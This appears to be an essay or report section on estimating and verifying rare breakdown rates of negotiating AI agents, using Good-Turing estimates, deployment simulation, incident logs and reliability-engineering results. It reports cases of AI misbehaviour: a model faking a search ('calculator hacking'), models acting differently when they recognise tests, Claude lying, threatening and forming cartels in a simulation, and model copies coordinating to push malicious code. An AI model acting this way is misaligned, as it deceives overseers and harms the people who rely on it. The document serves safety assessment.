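The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gauges how much risk comes from types of failure that haven't appeared yet. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ random episodes, the estimated chance that the next episode will produce a new type is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose 10,000 random negotiations include 50 breakdowns, four of which are each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next negotiation will produce a new type of breakdown is then 4 in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for a breakdown of any type.

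This works because the developer can set aside one of the 10,000 episodes at random and treat it as the next one. Its type would be new to the developer only if no other episode shared it, which is true of four episodes.

The estimate can be very imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of types. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

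$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}} .$$

For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points, more than 100 times the estimate. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million episodes. Li and colleagues' betting method gave tighter upper bounds than Good-Turing on real sessions with coding agents.

If there have been no breakdowns, no type of breakdown has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. *STADS* (2018), which applies Good-Turing to software testing, avoids this by counting every kind of program behaviour, not only errors. If no error has appeared, any error would be a new kind of behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the chance of new behaviour is therefore an upper limit on the chance of an error.

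A developer could similarly sort negotiations by the sequence of offers, threats and concessions. If 12 of 10,000 clean episodes each followed a sequence seen in no other episode, the estimated Good-Turing limit would be 12 in 10,000. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 3 in 10,000 from the same record, so Good-Turing is more useful once some breakdowns have occurred and the developer has fixed the known types.

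The number of types seen once also depends on how finely the developer divides breakdowns into types. If two of the four unique breakdowns were misunderstandings about currency, one by a buyer and one by a seller, merging them into one type would lower the estimate from 4 to 2 in 10,000.

Good-Turing requires random sampling, so a developer can't apply it to the results of a search. If the developer reruns the four scenarios with unique breakdowns and each breaks down in the same way again, every type has now occurred at least twice. The estimate falls to zero, although the developer has learned nothing about unseen types. A search that favours new behaviour can instead raise the estimate. Li and colleagues extend their method to tasks chosen from a different distribution, but the developer must know how that distribution differs from ordinary use. A language model that freely rewrites scenarios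 doesn't provide that information.

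## What observation of deployed systems can add

Only records of ordinary use can show how often each scenario comes up, which importance sampling and adversarial search leave unknown. Deployment also supplies far more episodes than any test. Bounding the breakdown rate at one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a breakdown, and agents that conduct ten million episodes a day would complete that many in about seven hours.

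But the developer gets this evidence only after exposing people to the risk. If the true rate is one in a million, those 3 million episodes will contain three breakdowns on average, and estimating the rate precisely would take about 100 breakdowns. Those breakdowns may be acceptable if each one is a lost sale, but not if each one is an act of sabotage.

A gradual release limits the damage. Suppose the developer hopes for a rate of one in a million, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A full release would cause about 1,000 breakdowns on the first day. If the new agents handled only 1% of episodes, they would cause about ten, which is enough to show that the rate is higher than hoped. However, collecting 3 million episodes would then take 30 days.

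### Replaying past conversations

Records of one model's deployment can also help predict how the next model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. They take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, they test the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

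In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. Their median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and they expect to reduce those differences.

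A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, did about as well on average. The simulation was more useful when rates changed, beating the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Agreement between forecast and outcome is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same grader produced both numbers. If the grader raises false alarms equally often in simulated and real traffic, both rates will be too high but will still match.

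OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For three of the four models, the sample contained about 200,000 conversations. Behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and 37% of such samples would contain no instances. The method can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they are more common than this. For GPT-5.4, the threshold was about 1 in 35,000, even assuming that the audit notices any kind that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

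None of the 20 categories concerns bargaining. The main study also left out business accounts and traffic from developers who build products on the models, where most agents that negotiate for companies would probably appear.

### Counterparts that respond

Deployment Simulation keeps the preceding conversation fixed and regenerates a single reply. This works for detecting an invented fact, which is visible in the reply itself, but a failure to reach agreement depends on what the other party does next.

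Suppose a buyer's agent has offered 84 for the used machine and the seller wants 95. In the replay, a new agent replaces the buyer's agent, repeats the offer of 84 and calls it final. The replay records this ultimatum, but it can't show whether the seller would have accepted, made another offer or left. The history may also be unrealistic for the new agent. If it would have opened with a much lower offer, the talks might never have reached 84 and 95.

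If 1% of an agent's replies contain an ultimatum, independently of one another, and the agent writes ten replies per negotiation, about 10% of negotiations will include at least one ultimatum. Without the counterparts' responses, the share of negotiations that break down over an ultimatum could be anywhere from zero, if counterparts always give in, to about 10%, if they always leave.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting behaviour that shows up in individual replies.

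A developer could have another model play the counterpart. Williams and colleagues did something similar for coding agents, whose tools respond to what the agent does. Using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees, they had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code and past tool responses.

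A negotiating counterpart is harder to simulate, because the developer usually doesn't know the other company's instructions or price limits. The developer can at least check the simulation against real negotiations after release, as Williams and colleagues did with their forecasts.

### When ordinary use changes

A record of past use predicts future use only if the two are similar. A change in the mix of situations that a system encounters is called distribution shift, and it can raise the breakdown rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose one type of scenario makes up 0.1% of negotiations, and 1% of those break down. That type contributes 1 breakdown per 100,000 negotiations. If it grows to 5% of negotiations and still breaks down at the same rate, it contributes 50 per 100,000.

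The developer can recalculate the overall rate with the new frequencies, as with importance sampling, but the result is only as precise as the recorded breakdown rate for each type. A million past negotiations would include about 1,000 of this type, with ten breakdowns among them, which is compatible with a rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. This type could therefore contribute from 24 to 92 breakdowns per 100,000 future negotiations.

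Such shifts can happen quickly. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Older records can give much worse forecasts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models to forecast real-world misbehaviour. The forecasts were fairly good for ordinary chat. For the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest, and the old conversations contain little work of that kind.

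Recalculating the mix can't help with situations missing from the record, such as a new counterpart. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. This variation could prevent some breakdowns and cause others.

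Higher stakes are a similar problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees who had volunteered and received $100 each to spend. The median price was $12, and Anthropic notes that agents acting in a world of corporations might face very different incentives. An absence of failures in such a market is weak evidence about contracts worth millions, where a company has more reason to bluff or hold out.

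The agents change too. Anderson reports that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. A breakdown rate measured before such a change in training would not have applied afterwards.

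### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, and conventional tests are easy to recognise, so deployment can provide evidence that more test runs can't. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. The conventional tests included a prisoner's dilemma, a game of dividing forces between battlefields and a test of collusion between agents, and GPT-5.2 identified all of the about 300 transcripts from each.

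A model's written reasoning may not show whether it recognises a test. In the 300 runs of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2's written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The model may not have considered the possibility until someone asked, or it may have recognised the test without writing so.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. The models' internal activity partly distinguished benchmark questions from users' messages, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this distinction. The internal difference doesn't prove that the models believed they were being tested, since benchmark questions also differ from ordinary messages in style.

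Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

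For bargaining, the error could be large. Suppose two agents break down once in 1,000 real negotiations, but recognise 99% of tests and never break down in those. Their breakdown rate in tests will be 1 in 100,000. A developer who ran 30,000 test episodes would have a 74% chance of seeing no breakdowns, and would then calculate an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Running more episodes would make the estimate of the test rate more precise without correcting this error. Tests could also overstate the breakdown rate, if agents take risks when they recognise a test that they would avoid in real negotiations.

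### Incident reports and the missing denominator

Incident reports show what has already gone wrong. Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation describes three recent cases. One is the attack on Hugging Face. In another, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, and Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to several Claude agents.

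These cases show that failures involving several agents happen in practice. But in all three, the agents worked together when they shouldn't have, which is almost the opposite of failing to reach a deal. Two of the three began during safety or capability testing, not in customers' use. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, since training agents to compete could lead to conflict instead. Behaviour seen in deployment inspired Anthropic's experiment with three agents and conflicting instructions, but Anthropic doesn't say how often that behaviour occurs.

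Developers' publications do little to fill the gap. Anderson looked for multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The only ones were Vending-Bench Arena and, in the card for Claude Opus 5, some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities.

Even a long list of bargaining failures would not give a rate. If agents conduct $N$ negotiations, a fraction $p$ break down and people report a fraction $r$ of the breakdowns, the expected number of reports is

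$$N \times p \times r .$$

Twenty reported breakdowns could come from 10 million negotiations with every breakdown reported, a breakdown rate of 2 in a million. They could also come from 1 million negotiations with 1% of breakdowns reported, a rate of 2 in 1,000.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of times AI systems are used is rarely public, and that incident databases built from news stories favour sudden, dramatic events. An impasse between two purchasing agents would probably never appear in one. Incident-reporting laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and they don't require public disclosure.

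The number of cases behind incident reports can be unclear. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for reports of chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of cases behind those reports rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 reports described large groups of users.

Data on self-driving cars have the same problem, even though crash reports are mandatory. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, warns that its figures don't account for the number of vehicles or the miles they travelled, because manufacturers hold that information.

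Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends, which are less sensitive to a constant reporting bias. If reports of breakdowns triple while negotiations increase tenfold, the breakdown rate has fallen by 70%, provided that people report the same share of breakdowns as before. That share may rise after a widely publicised incident, when people start looking for others.

### Logs that would allow a rate to be computed

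Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep records of agents' inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool use, with timestamps and model versions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes describing an incident as a trajectory, with message histories and execution logs. Both proposals are meant to help explain incidents, but estimating a breakdown rate also requires records of the negotiations in which nothing went wrong.

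| What to record | Why the rate depends on it |
|---|---|
| Every episode, with an identifier shared by both sides | Gives the denominator and prevents double counting |
| Both agents' models, versions and instructions | Separates pairings that rarely fail from those that often do |
| Stakes, deadline, outside options and price limits | Separates breakdowns from correct no-deals and allows for changes in the mix |
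| Outcome, time taken and any use of force | Separates impasse, delay and conflict |
| Near misses, such as withdrawn threats and human interventions | Shows how often talks approach the worst outcomes |

Price limits are the hardest information to obtain. In *Project Deal*, interviews recorded the lowest price people would accept for their belongings and what they would pay for other people's. The agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, but the unsold items aren't necessarily breakdowns, because many may have had no willing buyer. Anthropic could use the recorded limits to check which failed negotiations had a price that suited both sides. Competing companies would be reluctant to share their limits with each other, but each could give them to a trusted third party that reports only whether they overlapped.

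Retention rules can also delete the records needed to count all negotiations, which is the denominator of the failure rate. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. This protects users' privacy and preserves evidence about known failures, but someone who studied the logs a year later would find mostly failures. A developer could avoid this by permanently storing daily totals for each type of scenario and pairing, and keeping a random sample of uneventful negotiations for as long as the flagged ones.

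Near misses are useful because they are more common than the disasters they precede. Suppose the logs show 500 threats in 10 million negotiations. The developer could restart simulated negotiations from those threats, as in staged simulation, and might find that 2% end in a hostile act. The estimated rate of threats followed by hostile acts would then be one per million negotiations. The frequency of threats would come from real use, so only the 2% figure would depend on how realistically the simulated counterparts respond.

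## Whether a hard constraint or tail-risk threshold can be verified

A developer who has tested two agents and studied their logs still has to decide whether to release them. The evidence needed depends on which of these claims the developer wants to make:

- Conflict between the agents is impossible.
- The probability of conflict is below a stated limit.
- The expected cost of conflict is acceptable.

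A hard constraint such as "conflict must never occur" seems to require claiming that conflict is impossible. A tail-risk threshold usually limits a probability, and a weighted objective depends on the expected loss.

### What it takes to establish each claim

One valid example of conflict is enough to disprove a claim that conflict is impossible, but no number of episodes without conflict can prove the claim. If agents come into conflict once in a billion episodes, a test of a million episodes has a 99.9% chance of showing no conflict. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. It argues that searching for inputs that cause such a behaviour can't make developers confident that it will never occur, because there are too many inputs to search.

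In practice, "never" often means "not during the life of the system", which is a claim about probability. Aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of an aircraft type (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). Engineers translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

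Verifying a claim about a system's entire lifetime requires a very large test. If agents will conduct a billion episodes and the developer wants a 95% chance of no conflicts, the conflict rate has to be below about 1 in 20 billion per episode. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 58 billion episodes without a conflict, 58 times as many as in the deployment.

An expected cost combines probability and severity, so a developer can't bound it without bounding both. A conflict that happens once in a million episodes and destroys the value of ten million deals has an expected cost of ten deals per episode, which is more than the agents could earn if every negotiation succeeded. A test of 30,000 episodes would still have a 97% chance of missing the conflict.

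### Pass rules for a limit of 1 in 1,000

Requiring 2,995 independent episodes without a breakdown, for a limit of 1 in 1,000, rejects many good systems. A developer can approve more of them by running a larger test and allowing a few breakdowns, under a rule fixed in advance. The table shows how often systems with different true rates would pass.

| Pass rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
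|---|---|---|---|
| No breakdowns in 2,995 episodes | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most 3 in 7,755 | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| At most 12 in 19,450 | 5% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

Comparing two systems takes even more episodes. If one breaks down once in 1,000 episodes and the other twice, the developer needs about 23,500 episodes per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. *Worse Together* reports 46 million tokens per episode for teams of agents. At that rate, the 47,000 episodes for both systems would use about 2.2 trillion tokens.

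### The average loss in the worst cases

A limit on the breakdown rate treats a lost sale and an act of sabotage alike. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, takes severity into account. It is the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \ell(u)\,du ,$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the loss that only a fraction $u$ of episodes exceed.

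Suppose one episode in 100 ends in an impasse with a loss of 20, and one in 10,000 ends in sabotage with a loss of 10,000. Sabotage then makes up a tenth of the worst 0.1% of episodes, and impasses make up the rest. The average loss in this group is $0.1 \times 10{,}000 + 0.9 \times 20 = 1{,}018$.

A test of 5,000 episodes leaves only five observations in the worst 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that none of them is an act of sabotage, in which case the developer's estimate is 20. If one of them is, the estimate is 2,016. No possible result is close to the true value of 1,018. A test of five million episodes would contain about 500 acts of sabotage and give a good estimate.

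A record without losses can still put an upper bound on the conditional value at risk, but only if the developer knows the largest possible loss. After 5,000 episodes without any loss, the breakdown rate could be as high as 0.06%, in which case breakdowns would make up 60% of the worst 0.1% of episodes. If no breakdown can cause a loss above 10,000, the conditional value at risk is at most 6,000.

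### Whether other gains can offset a conflict

A weighted objective can permit trade-offs that many people would reject. Suppose one catastrophic conflict counts the same as a million lost deals. An agent that closes deals in an additional 0.5% of its negotiations could then cause five more catastrophes per billion episodes and still get the same score. At ten million episodes a day, that is about 18 more catastrophes a year. A higher weight would change the numbers, but the main argument for a hard constraint is that any finite weight allows some trade-off of this kind.

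Philosophers call a hard constraint a lexical priority, meaning that no quantity of a lesser good can outweigh it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. If the constraint forbids any risk of a violation, it forbids almost everything, because almost every action carries some risk. If it forbids only actions that are certain to violate it, it almost never applies.

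A probability limit avoids both extremes but can give inconsistent answers. If the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophic conflict, a developer may release either of two systems that each carry a 0.6% chance, but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 1.2%. Huemer gives the example of a criminal court that convicts people on less than absolute certainty. The court may be right to convict in each case, but over many cases it will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

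*Morality, Uncertainty* defends constraints against this objection. Lee-Stronach proves that a rule can't avoid the inconsistency if it judges each action in isolation against a fixed limit, but argues that other constraints can. For example, a constraint could compare the available actions and forbid any that fails to minimise a certain kind of wrong. A developer could similarly choose the system with the lowest risk of conflict and consider other merits only to break ties. But the developer would need to know which system is safest, and comparing rates of rare events takes very large tests. A simpler remedy is to set one limit for all deployments together and divide it among them.

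Testing can't verify a hard constraint that requires conflict to be impossible. A regulator that demanded such evidence would have to either reject every system or approve systems without adequate evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe aviation practice as an example of the second outcome. In their view, the rules called for a very low probability of failure, but nobody could demonstrate it, so certifiers relied on other, insufficient evidence. They acknowledge that some people considered this a caricature.

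A rule against any impasse has an additional flaw, because even ideal negotiators must lose some worthwhile deals when their limits are private.

A weighted objective doesn't avoid the verification problem. After 1,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the breakdown rate is 0.3%. If a breakdown is as bad as losing 10,000 deals, the expected loss could be as high as 30 deals per episode, although each episode can produce only one deal. It would take 30,000 clean episodes to show that the expected loss is below one deal per episode, and three million to show that it is below a hundredth of a deal.

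If a breakdown loses only the deal, the first 1,000 episodes are enough to bound the expected loss at 0.003 deals per episode. Weighting therefore works well for ordinary impasses, but for rare catastrophes it needs about as much evidence as a strict probability limit.

### What engineers found about ultra-reliable software

Engineers faced the same problem with the computers that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is then

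$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without one. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, and a 95% chance requires 19 billion.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing needed, but most of the confidence must then come from that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who tests a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim it has an even chance of surviving a million hours must essentially have believed this before testing. A developer's track record usually isn't strong enough to justify that belief. If ten earlier products all met the target and the assessor has no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't.

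*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli from the same period, reaches a similar conclusion. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make such tests practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model to data from one program and found that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused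 an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

Negotiating agents are easier to test in one respect, because simulated negotiations can run much faster than real ones. A negotiation that takes two companies a week might take simulated agents a few minutes, and a developer can run many simulations at once. Butler and Finelli note that this kind of speedup makes testing practical for slow systems. They calculate that a program that receives one input a month, but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing.

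Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheaper computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test environment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. In bargaining tests, these doubts would concern the simulated counterparts and the parser. They also reject a claim others had attributed to them, that no test can support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

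### Doubts about the safety argument

The argument for a very low failure rate may itself be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) include this possibility in the estimate. If an assessor has confidence $c$ that the failure probability is at most $q_L$, and believes that it can't exceed $q_H$ even if the argument is wrong, the expected probability of failure is at most

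$$c\,q_L + (1-c)\,q_H .$$

Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most one in a billion, and believes that it can't exceed 1 in 1,000. The upper bound on the overall probability of failure is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed limit. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming a limit of one in a trillion at the same confidence would make practically no difference.

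Strigini (2025) suggests adding backup claims, which would still hold if the main argument failed. For example, with 90% confidence that the failure probability is below one in ten million, and a worst-case failure probability of 1 in 100, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If separate evidence also gives the assessor 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the bound falls to about 1.1 in 10,000. For negotiating agents, such evidence could come from restrictions that apply however the agents behave.

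Industries have responded differently to these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that aviation guidance leaves out methods for predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods didn't give trustworthy results. The UK nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good engineering and for independent checks, including statistical testing. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, UK nuclear guidelines said that nobody should assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower overall risk has to add separate safety mechanisms.

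### Restricting actions and stakes

A developer can prevent some kinds of conflict by removing the actions they require. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents, for example, one agent could shut the others out of a shared system. This would be impossible if no agent had permission to change the others' access, as long as the permissions worked as intended. The developer also has to assume that the remaining actions can't cause similar harm. An agent that can only send messages can still make threats or persuade an employee to act on its behalf.

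A simple program that blocks forbidden actions can support stronger claims than a second complex agent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied a similar arrangement in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them had helped assess the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The main protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. But a much simpler, hard-wired backup could also shut down the reactor, and engineers might reasonably believe the backup had no design faults.

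Littlewood and Rushby show that if the complex system fails with probability $p_A$ and the simple one contains a relevant fault with probability $p_B$, the chance of both failing is at most $p_A \times p_B$. For example, if an agent attempts sabotage once in 10,000 episodes and the developer is 99% sure that the blocking program is free of relevant faults, the chance of successful sabotage is at most one in a million per episode. The calculation is valid because a program without relevant faults works in every episode, however difficult.

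The one-in-a-million figure averages a 99% chance that sabotage never succeeds with a 1% chance that it succeeds in up to one in 10,000 episodes. At ten million episodes a day, the second possibility would mean up to 1,000 successful acts of sabotage a day. The calculation also treats the 1% and the one in 10,000 as known, but one mistaken assumption about what counts as sabotage could make both estimates too low.

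This argument doesn't work for two complex programs, because both will probably have faults and may fail on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, in which simultaneous errors were much more common than if the versions had failed independently. Testing can't easily rule this out when failures are rare. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no simultaneous failures, even though they are about 1,000 times as common as independence would imply.

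A cap on the stakes limits the damage from each breakdown, but not its probability. If no breakdown can destroy more than the value of 100 deals, an upper bound of 0.3% on the breakdown rate limits the average loss to 0.3 deals per episode instead of 30. The cap must cover all the damage, and a limit on the contract price may not do so if an agent can sabotage other property. Losses can also add up when agents split a large contract into many small ones or when one market condition causes hundreds of breakdowns at once. A developer could reduce that risk by also limiting the total value at stake each day.

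### Proofs about the protocol

Proofs can show that something is impossible, which tests can't do. Littlewood and Strigini mention proofs that a communication protocol can never get stuck, or that a system produces a certain output only if two components agree. A developer could similarly prove that a payment can't go through unless both agents approve it.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain an error, although they expected better techniques to make this much less likely. The more fundamental problem they raise is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its environment, which may not match reality.

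In a hypothetical protocol for selling a used machine, a program steps in if the buyer and seller haven't agreed after six rounds. It compares their stated limits and, if these overlap, sets a price halfway between them. If both parties must accept that price, a developer can prove that an impasse is impossible whenever the stated limits overlap. But a buyer who would pay 100 may state a limit of 85, and a seller who would accept 80 may state 90, because each hopes for a better price. The program then finds no overlap and the sale fails, even though the real limits overlap. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only stated limits.

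Proofs about strategic behaviour need further assumptions. DiGiovanni's bargaining model, for instance, includes only two agents at a time, leaves out their developers' choices and doesn't explicitly account for reputation. A proof that two agents would always agree under these conditions might not hold when one of them could gain a reputation for toughness by refusing a deal.

### Human intervention

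A developer can require a person to approve every ultimatum, threat or irreversible action. This helps only if the system flags the right cases and the reviewer understands them, has time to respond and has the authority to stop the action. If the system ran ten million episodes a day and flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have to make 100,000 decisions a day.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of an agent's real mistakes than of the mistakes in a trial, because cases that mislead an agent may also mislead people. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 episodes, and reviewers missed 10% of dangerous mistakes in a trial. If they also miss 10% of the agent's real mistakes, one in 100,000 episodes will contain a dangerous mistake that they miss. If they miss half, the rate is one in 20,000.

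Intervention also makes it harder to learn from the record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that when a self-driving car brakes and nothing bad happens, this doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, if a reviewer stops a negotiation, the developer can't tell from the log whether it would have ended in conflict. The developer can simulate what would have happened, but then has to trust that the simulation is accurate.

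Logs also need to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad show that without this detail, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A record of human intervention should therefore show whether each mistake was a needless interruption or a missed danger.

### Staged release

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale use. Staged release partly solves this, because the developer uses evidence from a small deployment to decide whether to allow a larger one.

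Bishop and colleagues' 2022 method calculates how much further use a failure-free record can support. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that a system can never fail, the method gives a minimum of about 94% confidence that it will remain free of failures for five times as long as it has already run, whatever the assessor believes about the failure rate if the system does have faults. With 52% initial confidence, the assessor can have 90% confidence in failure-free operation for only half as long as the system has already run.

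Rapid growth uses up this margin quickly. Suppose agents conduct 100,000 episodes a day for 30 days without a conflict. With 90% initial confidence, this record of three million episodes supports another 15 million. The agents would take 150 days to run those at the same pace, but only a day and a half if the developer expanded to ten million episodes a day. Bishop and colleagues show the same effect for self-driving cars when a company increases production, but a developer can add copies of a software agent much faster than a factory can build cars.

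The initial confidence needs its own justification. Bishop and colleagues consider it more plausible for simple vehicles in controlled environments than for self-driving cars on public roads. A developer of negotiating agents might have good reason to believe that a short list of permitted actions makes sabotage impossible. If the parties have private limits, however, it would be unreasonable to believe that impasses are impossible.

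A developer who can't plausibly claim that failure is impossible can still learn from failure-free use. In an example from their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 100,000. It then takes about 1,000 failure-free uses for the expected probability of failure, including the remaining doubt, to fall to 1 in 10,000.

Dependence between episodes also weakens this evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that when assessors doubt that their tests are independent, a growing record without failures can eventually reduce their confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit. This can happen because a very long record without failures may suggest that the tests keep repeating the same result. It doesn't happen if the system might have no faults.

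If a failure occurs during the release, the developer may want to fix it and start a new record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites a more cautious approach, which counts both the failure and the earlier successes and assumes the fix made no difference. Even this may not be cautious enough if the fix introduces a new fault.

Staged release also assumes that each stage resembles the next, but early customers may choose smaller contracts and more cooperative counterparts than later customers do. The developer can make the stages more comparable by introducing new types of contract and counterpart gradually and keeping a separate record for each type.
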